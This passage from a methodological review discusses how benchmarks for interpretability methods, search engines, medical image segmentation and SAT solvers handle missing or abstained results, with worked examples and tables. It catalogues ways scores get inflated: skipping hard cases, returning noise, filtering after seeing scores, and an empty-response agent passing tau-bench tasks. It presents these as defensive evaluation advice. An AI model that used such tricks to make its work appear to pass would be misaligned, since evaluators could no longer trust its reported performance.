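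They also report AUROC, here the probability that REX scores a good explanation higher than a poor one. It ranges from 0.67 to 0.99 across five datasets. Scoring explanations by the target model's confidence in its prediction did much worse. On a sleep dataset, confidence had an AUROC of 0.24, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so explanations tended to be worse when the model was more confident.

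In these datasets, an explanation counted as poor if it was among the 10% least faithful or the 10% least stable, or if it failed a simulated plausibility check. REX's scores partly reflect this set-up, because REX receives measurements of faithfulness and stability as inputs. A test with real people avoids this overlap. Five people rated each of 1,050 explanations of a model that estimates the chance of scoring from a football shot. REX showed some ability, though a weak one, to recognise the explanations that people disliked, with an AUROC of 0.64 compared with 0.53 for the best alternative.

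Stradiotti and colleagues also removed explanations from the user study when the raters disagreed on them. They removed the same explanations for every rejector, so the comparison between rejectors is fair. But the 0.64 covers only explanations the raters agreed on, and REX might do worse on the others.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, go further and replace the explanations they reject. They use an amortized explainer, a network trained to predict in one step the attribution map that a much slower method would produce. A second model estimates which of these quick explanations are poor. The error is the mean squared difference between the quick map and the slow method's map. The first two columns below are their results when they keep the half of the explanations that the second model rates as better. The last column is calculated from the first two, since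 the overall error is the average of the errors on the two halves.

| Dataset | All inputs | Half they keep | Other half (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News sharing | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Restaurant and business reviews | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxic text | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues report the errors for both the half of the explanations they keep and the half they reject. They also plot the error at every level of coverage, which amounts to a risk-coverage curve. On the income and toxicity data, the rejected half has about eight times the error of the kept half. If they had reported only the kept half, the quick explainer's error would have looked less than a quarter of its actual size.

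Each input in the rejected half then gets a blend of the quick explanation and a slower estimate. Every input therefore gets an explanation, although the paper uses "coverage" to mean the share of inputs that keep the quick one. The slower estimates need checking too, because on the news and toxicity data they were worse than the quick explanations. Substituting them raised the average error, while blending the two lowered it.

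This approach avoids missing explanations by using more computation. For a review of 100 words or word pieces, the slower estimate used in the text experiments takes 1,201 runs of the target model, while the quick explanation takes one. If half the inputs need the slower estimate, the average is about 600 runs. A benchmark that compared this system with one that abstains would have to report the computation used as well as the error.

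### Abstaining on components

Certified Circuits, the 2026 method from Anani and colleagues, abstains on components instead of whole cases, based on 1,000 runs of circuit discovery. In the main image experiments, each circuit is for one class of object with 50 images, and every run drops each image with a probability of 0.6, leaving about 20. Let *p* be the probability that a run includes a particular component. The rule has a threshold τ between 0.5 and 1:

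- in, if *p* > τ
- out, if 1 − *p* > τ
- abstain otherwise

At the usual setting of τ = 0.95, the method abstains on a component that half of the runs include. The statistical test is stricter than the rule suggests, because 1,000 runs give only an estimate of *p* and the method makes 3,840 decisions at once. By the binomial formula, a component has to appear in about 98% of the runs to count as in. Some abstentions therefore reflect the computing budget. For example, the method would almost always abstain on a component with a true *p* of 0.96, though with enough extra runs it would count as in.

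In return, the decisions that remain come with a guarantee. They stay the same if someone adds, removes or swaps up to *r* images, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

and *p*_del is the probability of dropping an image. With τ = 0.95 and *p*_del = 0.6, the fraction is 1.17, so *r* is 1.

To score the circuit, Anani and colleagues keep the components marked in and set all the others to zero. The score therefore treats an abstention exactly like an out. These are the results for an image classifier called ResNet-101 on 100 classes from ImageNet, each at the circuit size with the highest accuracy:

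| | Accuracy | Share of components kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.78 | 1.000 |
| Ordinary circuit | 0.83 | 0.700 |
| Certified circuit | 0.95 | 0.336 |

The certified circuit is scored on every test image, so abstaining on components doesn't inflate accuracy the way skipping hard images would. If the method abstains on a component that the classifier needs, the circuit's accuracy falls.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the 0.95. Anani and colleagues tested the circuits on the same images they had used to find them. They also tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have an accuracy of 1. A circuit can therefore score higher than the full model, but if it is right on 95% of images and the model is right on 78%, the two must disagree on at least 17%. The gap is wider on ImageNet-A, a set of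 photographs chosen to fool classifiers. The full model gets 7% of them right and the certified circuits get 94%, so the circuits are not reproducing the model's behavior on these photographs. The improvement from certification also depends on how the underlying method ranks components. With two other ranking rules, certification raised ImageNet accuracy only from 0.80 to 0.82 and from 0.81 to 0.82.

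The certified ImageNet circuit leaves out about 66% of the components, but the main results table doesn't include the share of these that were abstentions. An appendix plots abstention rates. With 50 images per class and the circuit size fixed at 0.6, abstention rises towards 50% to 75% as the guarantee extends beyond about three changed images. With 500 images per class, it stays below 30% even when the guarantee covers 11 changed images.

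At the extreme, a guarantee against 59 changes requires dropping each image with probability 0.99. With 50 images, about 60% of runs would then leave the discovery method with no images. Accuracy drops in this setting, as expected.

Abstention rates matter most to an auditor who wants to know whether a particular component belongs to the circuit. Each component is then a case, so a method that abstains on half the components has 50% coverage, even though it classifies every image.

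### Circuit searches that end with nothing

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measure how much circuits change when the data or the settings change. Their search starts with the 30 highest-scoring edges and adds more, up to 2,000, until the selection contains a path from the model's input to its output. If there is still no path, they record that the search found no faithful circuit, but they don't report how often this happened.

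The results include unexplained blanks. One task asks a model to complete a sentence with a year later than the one it mentions. For Llama-3.2-1B on this task, six of the seven settings have a dash in every column. The searches may have failed or may never have been run. The model's instruction-tuned version has results for all seven settings.

"Faithful" also overstates the quality of the circuits that the search did find, because the stopping rule only requires a path. On the name task, the circuits for the instruction-tuned model disagree with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts, depending on the setting. These circuits still count as successes, so a success rate based on the rule would be a poor measure of how good the explanations are.

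A nearly empty circuit can even get a perfect stability score. Méloux and colleagues measure stability by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. On a task about matching verbs to subjects, seven of the eight settings for GPT-2 Small returned a single edge. When the researchers resampled the data, the index was 1.00, as it must be if the search returns the same edge every time. For two circuits with no edges, the index would be undefined, because it would be 0/0.

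Missing tasks also distort the paper's averages. Méloux and colleagues change the data by resampling the same prompts (the bootstrap), generating new prompts, and paraphrasing the prompts. They did not implement paraphrasing for the verb task, on which both Llama models have very high errors, so the published averages for paraphrasing leave out some of the hardest cases. The table below adds averages, calculated from the appendix, over the tasks and models shared by all three methods.

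| | Bootstrap | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit error, published | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Circuit error, shared tasks | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Jaccard index, published | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Jaccard index, shared tasks | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

In the published averages, paraphrasing gives half the error of new prompts, but on the shared tasks their errors are almost equal. The Jaccard index shifts in favor of paraphrasing, which gives somewhat more stable circuits than new prompts on the shared tasks. The main finding still holds, since the bootstrap has the highest error and the lowest stability in both sets of averages.

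### Two filters in *Query Circuits*

Other studies remove cases before computing a score. Wu and Barez do this in a gender-bias experiment that tests whether more faithful circuits are more useful for changing a model's behaviour. They start with 986 prompts such as "The doctor said that" and apply two filters.

The first filter keeps a prompt if GPT-2 Small gives the stereotypical gender a probability at least 0.5 higher than the other gender, which leaves 50 prompts. This filter depends only on the target model, so any circuit method would start from the same 50. For the second filter, Wu and Barez find ten circuits per prompt, one from the prompt itself and nine from paraphrases. They keep the prompt only if the best circuit scores above 0.8 on NDF, their bounded faithfulness score, which leaves 32 prompts. This filter depends on the explanation method, so a weaker method would keep fewer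 prompts, and probably easier ones.

They then use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's activations into features people can often interpret. For each prompt, they switch off the gender-related features in the best of the ten circuits and, separately, in the worst. On average, this reduced the bias by 0.81 logits with the best circuits and 0.23 logits with the worst. Measured in probability, the effect is small even with the best circuits, where the bias fell by 0.06 from 0.54.

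The second filter makes sense for this comparison because it guarantees that every prompt has at least one good circuit. But the 0.81 excludes the 18 prompts that had none, which are 36% of those with a strong bias, so it would overestimate how much bias the technique removes from a typical biased prompt.

An appendix shows roughly how inflated. There, Wu and Barez keep all 50 prompts, find one circuit for each, and report two groups:

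| | Prompts | Average fall in bias (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| NDF above 0.8 | 27 | 0.91 |
| NDF of 0.8 or below | 23 | 0.32 |
| All prompts (calculated) | 50 | 0.64 |

Reporting only the first group would have overstated the average by more than 40%. The prompts in that group had a slightly stronger bias before the experiment (3.4 logits, compared with 3.1), and Wu and Barez found that faithful circuits are easier to find when the model is confident. But that difference is too small to explain the result, since switching off the features removed about 27% of the bias in the first group and 10% in the second.

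The headline results of *Query Circuits* average over every question in each dataset, so they avoid this problem. Its worked example is selected, however. Wu and Barez use the first prompt in the dataset with both a strong bias and a 100-edge circuit whose NDF is above 0.9. Stating the rule is good practice and shows that they didn't pick the most attractive diagram. But that prompt is number 107, and they don't report how many earlier prompts failed because the model wasn't biased and how many because the circuit wasn't faithful.

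### Features without a description

The worked example also depends on automated descriptions of features. Researchers typically produce a description by showing a language model passages on which the feature is active and asking what the passages have in common. They then score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other passages. A rarely active feature provides too few passages for either step, so a description pipeline may skip any feature with fewer than a minimum number.

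The coverage of such a pipeline depends on whether it is measured by features or by activity. If the pipeline describes 7,000 of an autoencoder's 10,000 features, and the skipped features account for only 1% of all activity, it covers 70% of the features but 99% of the activity. The 99% figure suits someone who wants a summary of what the model usually does. The 70% figure is more relevant to an auditor looking for rare behaviour, because a feature for an unusual and dangerous topic is likely to be among those skipped.

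Skipping features can bias a comparison between two autoencoders because their averages leave out different features. If rare features are harder to describe, the autoencoder with more of them could get the better average because the pipeline skips more of its hard cases. Comparing two description methods avoids this problem if they use the same autoencoder, text and minimum, since they then skip the same features.

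Wu and Barez's example leaves out features in another way. They use existing descriptions and record only the five most active features for each word or word piece, which gives at most 30 per component for their six-piece prompt. A weakly active feature can't appear in the diagram, even if it affects the answer.

### The success rate of attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influence one another, and eventually the output, on a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues estimated in 2025 that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. This estimate is valuable because their detailed case studies, including those on poems and arithmetic, come from the successes, and a reader who saw only those could easily conclude that the method nearly always works.

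The estimate is hard to use as a measure of coverage, though. "Satisfying" is the researchers' own judgement, and another team might judge the same graphs differently. The estimate also doesn't separate prompts with unreadable graphs from those with readable but uninteresting ones. That difference matters to an auditor, because a readable graph with nothing surprising in it may be the reassurance they wanted.

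*Query Circuits* (2026) also explains individual prompts and allows a rough comparison. Of the 50 biased prompts, 27 (54%) had a circuit with an NDF above 0.8 at the first attempt, and 32 (64%) did when Wu and Barez chose the best of ten. Both rates are much higher than a quarter, but they measure something easier. The prompts are short and the model's answers to them are strongly biased, whereas Lindsey and colleagues tried their method on a wide range of tasks. A high NDF also shows only that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, not that anyone understands it. Wu and Barez acknowledge that circuits with hundreds or thousands of edges are hard to inspect.

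## How do other fields stop missing answers from raising a score?

Explanation researchers have no common rule for scoring cases where a method returns no explanation. Researchers in several other fields have had to write such a rule, often because they run public competitions where participants could raise their scores by skipping cases. Most of these rules assign a bad score to each missing answer, and the hard part is choosing that score.

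### Search engines

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) compares search systems on a shared set of queries. Its standard scoring program, trec_eval, reads a file of a system's results and a file of relevance judgements. If a system finds nothing for a query, the query is absent from the results file, and by default the program leaves that query out of the average.

By default, version 8.1 of the scoring program trec_eval averages only over the queries for which a system returns results. This lets researchers test a system on a subset of the queries, but the documentation warns that it also hides the failure of a system that wrongly retrieves nothing (NIST, 2006). The `-c` option averages over every query in the judgements file and gives each missing query a 0. NIST's example of official TREC usage includes this option. Its effect can be shown with average precision, which runs from 0 to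 1 and rewards putting relevant documents near the top. If a system returns results for 40 of 50 queries and has an average precision of 0.30 on each, its mean is 0.30 by default and 0.24 with `-c`.

According to the documentation, 0 is reasonable for the standard TREC measures but "may or may not be reasonable" for others. For example, one of the program's minor measures is the rank of the first relevant document, so 1 is the best possible result, but the program returns 0 if there is no such document. If a system ranks its first relevant document fifth on 40 queries and finds none on another ten, those ten failures improve its average rank from 5 to 4.

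The geometric mean averages logarithms, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined, so the program first raises any average precision below 0.00001 to that value. In the example, ten queries at 0.00001 would lower the geometric mean from 0.30 to 0.04. If a program instead added 0 to the sum of the logarithms for each missing query, it would give those queries a perfect score, since the logarithm of 1 is 0, and the geometric mean would rise to 0.38.

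The bug report *Incorrect MAP evaluation* concerns the same choice in Galago, another search toolkit. Galago counted only the queries that appeared in the results. One contributor suggested using the count from the judgements file, printing a warning, or writing a placeholder line for each query with no results. The placeholder is the most informative option because it distinguishes a query that the system tried from one that the researcher never ran.

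### Medical image competitions

In a biomedical image competition, teams typically receive test images, run their own software, and send back the results, so they can look at the results first and leave some out.

*Is the winner really the best?* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) examined 150 such competitions, which contained 549 tasks. For 82% of the tasks, it found no information about how the organisers handled missing results. Several competitions ignored missing values when averaging.

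To test whether a team could improve its rank by withholding poor results, Maier-Hein and colleagues obtained case-by-case scores from the organisers of segmentation competitions held in 2015. They analysed 56 tasks, after excluding those with fewer than three algorithms or only one test case, and one for which the Hausdorff distance was unsuitable. For each algorithm, they deleted the results on every image where its Dice overlap was below 0.5, then recalculated the ranking from the mean of the remaining scores. Of the 419 algorithms that had not won, 25% would have come first. In 9% of the tasks, every team could have won this way.

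The experiment assumes that a team could recognise its own bad results by eye, without the correct answers. That seems reasonable for results with an overlap below 0.5, where the software has usually missed much of the object or marked a lot of something else. The experiment shows that the rules allowed teams to withhold such results, but it doesn't show that any team did. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) does list cheating among the reasons for missing cases, along with accidents and invalid output.

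The next table shows the effect with invented scores on 20 images, which was the median test set size. Team A scores 0.85 on 17 images and 0.30 on the other three. Team B scores 0.80 on all 20.

| | Missing cases ignored | Missing cases scored 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A submits everything | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| A withholds its three worst | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| B submits everything | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If missing cases score 0, A loses by withholding them. No team can gain by leaving out an image, because a Dice score can't be lower than 0.

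Competitions can also rank the teams separately on each image, put any team with no result last, and average the ranks. This works even for metrics that have no worst possible score. But when Maier-Hein and colleagues resampled the test images 1,000 times, the winner changed significantly more often under this method than when they averaged the scores before ranking. They advised organisers to weigh that instability against the better handling of missing values, and listed how to handle missing data as an open question.

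*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a later set of recommendations for validating image analysis, recommends replacing an undefined value with the worst possible one. A method's average then equals the lower end of its worst-case bounds. For a metric with no worst value, the guidance suggests a substitute. For example, it suggests the length of the image's diagonal for the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two outlines are at their worst point.

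That substitute can dominate the average. Suppose a method has a distance of 10 pixels on 19 images of 512 × 512 pixels and no result on the twentieth. Substituting the image diagonal, 724 pixels, raises the mean from 10 to 46. *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation* (2024) also permits substituting the largest distance found in any of the evaluations. If that were 60 pixels, the mean would be 12.5. A rival that averaged 20 pixels on all 20 images would beat the method under the first rule and lose to it under the second, which is a good reason to follow the paper's advice and document the choice. The paper also warns that Seaborn, a common plotting tool, leaves undefined and infinite values out of its box plots by default, so a chart can omit cases that the accompanying table includes.

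The worst-value rule is also wrong for an image with nothing to find. The software library *MeshMetrics* (2025) therefore returns the worst value if only one of the two masks is empty, and the best value if both are. Other tools handle empty masks inconsistently. The developers found discrepancies between Google DeepMind's code and the Metrics Reloaded code, and even between metrics within the same tool.

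### Undefined F-scores

Like an empty circuit, a classifier that never predicts the class of interest has a precision of 0/0, which can leave its F-score (F1) undefined. This tends to happen when the class is rare and the test set is small.

Cross-validation splits the data into small test sets called folds, tests a classifier on each fold after training it on the others, and combines the results. Forman and Scholz's *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (2010) gives a real example with four folds, each containing four positive cases. The classifier made no false positives. It found two of the positives in the first fold, none in the second, and all four in the third and fourth.

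| Treatment of the second fold | F-score |
|---|---|
| Skip it | 89% |
| Score it 0 | 67% |
| Add up the counts from all four folds, then calculate once | 77% |

Forman and Scholz tested which way of handling undefined folds gives an average closest to the true F-score. They simulated a classifier with a known F-score, such as 80%, on 1,000 cases in ten folds, repeated this a million times, and varied how rare the positive class was. Skipping undefined folds made the average too high when positives were rare, and scoring them 0 made it too low. Adding up the counts across folds before computing the F-score was almost unbiased.

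The size of the bias can be calculated from their set-up. If 1% of cases are positive and the folds are balanced, each fold has one positive. A classifier with 80% precision and recall then makes no positive prediction in about 16% of folds. The true value is 0.80, but the expected average is about 0.90 if the software skips those folds and about 0.75 if it scores them 0.

A score of 0 is too harsh, even though the F-score approaches 0 as a classifier finds fewer of the positives, because one missed case can take a small fold all the way to 0, while one extra success elsewhere raises the score by much less. Forman and Scholz point out that averaging with zeros favours classifiers that produce more false positives, because they almost always make at least one positive prediction. For the same reason, an explanation benchmark that scores empty results 0 could favour methods that name too many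 features.

Software can make this choice without the researcher noticing. Forman and Scholz found that one part of WEKA, a popular machine-learning toolkit, added up the counts across folds, while another averaged the scores from each fold. The Python library scikit-learn sets undefined scores to 0 by default and prints a warning. Its `zero_division` setting lets users choose 1 instead, or NaN, which removes the undefined score from the average.

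Adding up counts would also work for circuits with a known answer. Suppose three models each have 20 true edges. A method returns 20 edges for each of the first two models, of which 16 and 12 are right, and none for the third. The pooled counts are 28 true edges found, 12 false edges and 32 missed, which gives an F1 of 56/100 = 0.56. Averaging F1 across circuits would give 0.70 if the empty circuit were skipped and 0.47 if it scored 0. The empty circuit doesn't lower pooled precision, which is 28/40 = 0.70, so pooling helps only if the metric also counts missed edges. Pooling also gives large circuits more weight than small ones.

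### Time limits in solver competitions

A SAT solver takes a logical formula and determines whether any assignment of true and false to its variables makes the formula true. Some formulas would take years to solve, so competitions set a time limit and need a way to score the formulas a solver doesn't finish.

The usual answer is penalized average runtime, or PAR. With a time limit *T* and a multiplier *k*, each solved problem counts as the time it took and each unsolved one counts as *kT*:

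$$\text{PAR-}k = \frac{\text{total time on solved problems} + kT \times \text{number unsolved}}{\text{number of problems}}$$

The SAT Competition uses PAR-2, a score where lower is better and an unsolved formula counts as twice the time limit. Its *Competition Tracks* page sets a limit of 5,000 seconds for the main track, so an unsolved formula there counts as 10,000 seconds.

A larger multiplier gives more weight to solving problems and less to speed. Suppose two solvers attempt ten problems with a limit of 100 seconds.

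| | Solved | Time on each | PAR-1 | PAR-2 | PAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver | 8 | 10 s | 28 | 48 | 208 |
| Thorough solver | 9 | 60 s | 64 | 74 | 154 |

The thorough solver beats the fast one only when the multiplier is above 4.6. With a large enough multiplier, the solver that solves more problems always ranks first.

The multiplier often doesn't change the ranking. If one solver has the better PAR-1 score and also solves more problems, it stays ahead at every higher multiplier, because raising *k* can only widen its lead. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) reports the same order under PAR-1, PAR-2 and PAR-10 for three approaches that solved 89, 175 and 213 of 240 problems. The multiplier does change the size of the gap. The worst approach's score was 3.6 times the best one's under PAR-1 and 5.3 times under PAR-10.

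*Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2022) objects that the multiplier is arbitrary and that raising the time limit can improve a solver's score. For example, if a solver needs 10 seconds for half of its problems and 110 seconds for the rest, its PAR-2 score is 105 with a limit of 100 seconds and 60 with a limit of 120. PAR scores from competitions with different limits are therefore not comparable. The paper proposes that organisers first decide how much a solution is worth after a given time, then derive the score from that.

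PAR itself implies such a decision. Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, show that ranking solvers by PAR is equivalent to giving each solution a value of 1 − *t*/(*kT*), where *t* is the time it took, and each failure a value of 0. An immediate solution is worth 1, and a solution just before the deadline is worth 1 − 1/*k*, which is 0.5 under PAR-2 and 0.9 under PAR-10. These values are easier to debate than a multiplier, because an organiser can ask users whether a last-minute answer is worth half as much as an instant one.

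They then re-ranked the 2023 SAT Competition. With the official limit of 5,000 seconds, the winner stayed first for every multiplier. The time limit mattered more, because with the multiplier kept at 2 and the limit below about 1,000 seconds, the solver that had come fourth was the best. They also found that the winner beat two solvers under any scoring rule that prefers faster solutions, because at every point in time it had solved at least as many problems as either of them.

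Participants adapt to the rule a competition uses. The *International Competition on Graph Counting Algorithms 2023* (2023) ranked solvers by the number of problems solved, and a solver called Drifters spent 100 seconds preparing for each problem. PAR-2 would have ranked it lower, but the organisers note that its developers would not have chosen that strategy under PAR-2. Rescoring old results under a new rule therefore can't fully show who would have won if the competition had used that rule.

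Medians are a risky alternative to a penalty. *ParamILS* (2014), which describes a program for tuning solvers, reports that minimising the median runtime produced settings that timed out on a large share of problems, though always less than half. The median ignores how bad those failures are. Kerschke, Bossek and Trautmann (2018), in *How do Performance Indicator Parametrizations Influence the Assessment of Algorithm Portfolios?*, describe a solver that succeeds in eight runs out of ten, taking 0.8 of the time limit each time. Its median score is 0.80 whether the penalty multiplier is 10 or 100.

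Kerschke and colleagues suggest a score with no multiplier, which is the success rate times the share of the time limit left over. The first solver scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the second scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. This avoids an arbitrary multiplier but still requires a judgement about how to weigh failures against runtime. Few users would be indifferent between a solver that fails 20% of the time and one that fails 80% of the time. The underlying idea of treating runtime and success as separate objectives is more useful than multiplying them.

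Dividing a penalized score by another quantity can bring back the problem of small denominators. *On the evaluation of (meta-)solver approaches* (Amadini, Gabbrielli and colleagues, 2022) discusses programs that choose which solver to run on each problem. A common score, usually based on PAR-10, is the share of the gap between the best single solver and a perfect chooser that a program closes. On one set of problems that gap was tiny, because the best single solver already solved 99.65% of what a perfect chooser would. One program, RF, scored −19.16 on that set even though it solved more than 90% of the problems. Its scores on the other 14 sets totaled only 1.01.

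RF had the worst gap score of six programs but came first on another score, which mainly rewards being faster than each rival. RF was faster than ASAP on 11,983 problems and slower on 3,618, but ASAP, which had the best gap score, solved more problems overall. Amadini and colleagues think ASAP was the better program and that both scores exaggerate.

PAR needs no penalty for wrong answers because organisers deal with them separately. SAT Competition (2025) disqualifies a solver that produces an incorrect solution, and it counts a claim that no solution exists as unsolved if the proof checker runs out of time. A solver therefore can't improve its score by guessing.

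### Incomplete tables of results

Another way to treat missing results is to drop the same problems for everyone. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2025), which tests solvers on a richer kind of logical constraint, published one ranking on all its problems and another on only those that every solver supports. Some solvers can't handle very large integers and report problems that contain them as unsupported.

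Counting only the problems that every solver supported changed the winner in both main tracks. In the optimisation track, UWrMaxSat-SCIP ranked first when all 555 problems counted, with 358 solved, but fourth on the 420 that every solver supported. One solver, PRINTEMPS, accounted for 104 of the 135 problems removed. It never proves that a solution is the best possible, so it scored 0 in this ranking anyway. A benchmark that drops every case on which any method fails has the same weakness, because adding one weak method can change which of the others wins.

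Himmi and colleagues keep all the data and estimate where a missing system would have ranked. One version of their method is for benchmarks that publish a score for every test case, as an explanation benchmark could. They also calculate confidence intervals for comparisons between pairs of systems. They tested the approach on more than 131 million scores and found it more robust than existing methods. Later work, such as *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predicts the missing scores themselves.

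Their treatment is more lenient than the medical one because a developer who expects a low rank can gain by withholding a result. *Metrics reloaded* would let a benchmark rank that developer's method last, which removes the gain.

### What carries over to explanations

Solver competitions can treat every blank as a failure because each formula either has a solution or doesn't, and a good enough solver would find out which. Similarly, if judges found relevant documents for a query, a search system that returns none has missed something. In explanation benchmarks, there is also something to find when a model has a planted circuit or clearly performs a task, so it is fair to give a blank a bad score in those cases.

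MeshMetrics and SQuAD 2.0 can give full marks for a correct blank because each case comes with the right answer. An interpretability benchmark has no such answer key for an ordinary network and a single prompt. If it always gives a blank the worst score, it will penalize some methods that were right to return nothing.

A missing answer has to get the worst value for the metric being used, which isn't always 0. A 0 is the worst possible Dice score, but it is the best possible Max-Sensitivity, and it would also improve the average rank of the first relevant document. The area under a circuit's faithfulness curve has no lower limit, so a benchmark would have to choose a substitute for the worst score, like the image diagonal in segmentation. That choice could determine how the methods rank.

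Explanation benchmarks also lack the solver competitions' protection against guessing, where a SAT solver would be disqualified for returning an unfinished answer when time runs out. If a benchmark gives timeouts the worst score, Anchors could be changed to return whatever rule its search has reached at the time limit, without penalty.

Explanation benchmarks can directly adopt one precaution from Maier-Hein and colleagues, who recommend that teams submit their software in a container, a package that the organisers can run themselves, so that nobody can inspect the results and withhold the bad ones. If the organisers of an explanation benchmark ran the methods themselves, they would also know whether each blank came from a crash, a timeout or a deliberate abstention. A developer could still build a filter into the method, but the benchmark would then test the filter too.

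## Which reporting conventions prevent inflated scores?

No single reporting rule prevents every kind of inflation. A method can get an inflated score by skipping hard cases, returning nothing for every case, or returning noise so that no result counts as empty. Its developer can also inflate the score by filtering the cases after seeing the scores. None of this requires bad intent. For example, a time limit can make a method skip hard cases, and a bug can make it return noise.

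Suppose a method scores 0.7 on each of 80 easy cases and 0.2 on each of 20 hard ones, while a random explanation averages 0.1.

| What the developer submits | Coverage | Answered-only mean | All-case mean, empty = 0 | All-case mean, empty = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 explanations | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Only the 80 easy ones | 80% | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Nothing | 0% | undefined | 0.00 | 0.10 |
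| The 80 easy ones, plus noise for the other 20 | 100% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| All explanations, after deleting the 20 hard cases from the benchmark | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Skipping the hard cases raises the answered-only mean by 0.10 but lowers both all-case means. Submitting noise for the hard cases scores higher than leaving them blank if an empty result scores 0, but has no advantage if an empty result scores 0.1. Deleting the hard cases is the most effective way to inflate scores, because coverage is then calculated from the shorter list and stays at 100%.

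### Nine conventions against four tricks

In the next table, "stops" means the trick no longer raises the score, and "shows" means the score may still rise but readers can see why.

| Convention | Skipping hard cases | Returning nothing everywhere | Returning noise | Filtering after seeing scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the list of cases in advance | shows | shows | no | stops |
| Count each kind of empty result | shows | shows | no | no |
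| Lead with the all-case mean, and print coverage and the answered-only mean beside it | stops | stops | depends on the fill-in value | no |
| Compare methods on shared cases | partly | no | stops | no |
| Give worst-case bounds | shows | shows | no | no |
| Publish a risk-coverage curve | shows | shows | shows | no |
| Score null cases separately | no | shows | shows | no |
| List the score of an always-empty method | no | shows | no | no |
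| Make code report every undefined value | shows | shows | no | no |

Only a fixed list of cases stops researchers from filtering out cases, because every other convention applies to whatever cases are listed. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests AI agents on biology data, enforces its list automatically by taking the expected cases from a complete reference run and adding a failure for any that are missing from a later run. Researchers can also set the rules for exclusions in advance. A sample protocol in *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) requires researchers to exclude failed runs without replacing them and to report the share that failed. They may change the set-up if more than 10% of runs fail, provided that they disclose the change.

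Scoring methods only on shared cases, where every method returns an explanation, removes any advantage from facing easier cases. However, a method can still raise its score by withholding its own bad explanations, and if one method always returns nothing, there are no shared cases and no method can be scored. Empty results aren't penalized under this convention, so replacing them with noise can only lower a method's mean.

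Restricting a comparison to cases where every method returned a result can also change the verdict on a method that never fails. Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies*, reanalysed a comparison of seven statistical methods that should each raise a false alarm 5% of the time. In one setting, all seven produced a result in only 21% of runs. The simplest method, which always produced one, looked too cautious over all runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%, but too lax over that 21%, with a rate of about 7%.

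Comparing methods on shared cases is still legitimate when the question is narrower than which method is best overall. For example, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares language models on the questions for which every method gave valid output, to separate skill at abstaining from formatting failures.

Inflated scores are hardest to catch when a method returns noise instead of nothing, because no answers are missing. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) audits a benchmark for methods that rank the likely causes of a fault in a software system. One of them, CausalRCA, had stopped working properly after a change in software it depended on. On every case the audit tested, it returned the columns in the order of the input file, with no error and no drop in coverage. On one dataset it beat another method, CIRCA, by 0.184, because a duplicated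 column in 50 of the files lowered CIRCA's score. Once the auditors removed the duplicate, CIRCA led by 0.056.

Comparing each ranking with the order of the input columns exposed both bugs. The same check would catch an all-zero attribution map if the sorting function left its tied pixels in file order.

Null cases expose noise because a method that always returns something will return noise there too. A risk-coverage curve also exposes it. Risk rises towards full coverage if the method gives its noise low confidence, and is high even at low coverage if it gives its noise high confidence.

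Worst-case bounds need a lowest and a highest possible score, which some metrics lack. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) instead fills each gap with the worst and then the best result among the algorithms that finished that run. The resulting range isn't a true bound, since the missing result could lie outside it. According to the paper, the true values probably lie nearer the worst end, because results are usually missing in harder settings. Excluding the gaps often gave a figure near the middle of the range, and the paper defends exclusion as a conservative default. That is reasonable when the gaps belong to competing algorithms, but excluding gaps in one's own method would inflate its score.

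### What an always-empty baseline can reveal

An always-empty method takes almost no effort to run, and it has exposed a scoring flaw in at least one well-known benchmark. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent returning empty responses succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, while an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded on 35%. The benchmark's designers had deliberately made 38% of the tasks impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and an agent passed those if it left the database unchanged. Impossible tasks are a kind of null case, so scoring them separately would have shown that the empty agent passed all of them and none of the others.

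The score of an empty result can also appear on a leaderboard without anyone recognising it. In *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure*, Cao, Gang and Veluri (2026) audited a set of financial tests for language models. The scoring code for one test looks for an output that is exactly "Yes". Nine of the 34 published scores on that test matched, to four decimal places, the score the code gives when no output qualifies. The match doesn't prove that those nine models gave no usable answers, but a baseline row showing that score would have prompted someone to check.

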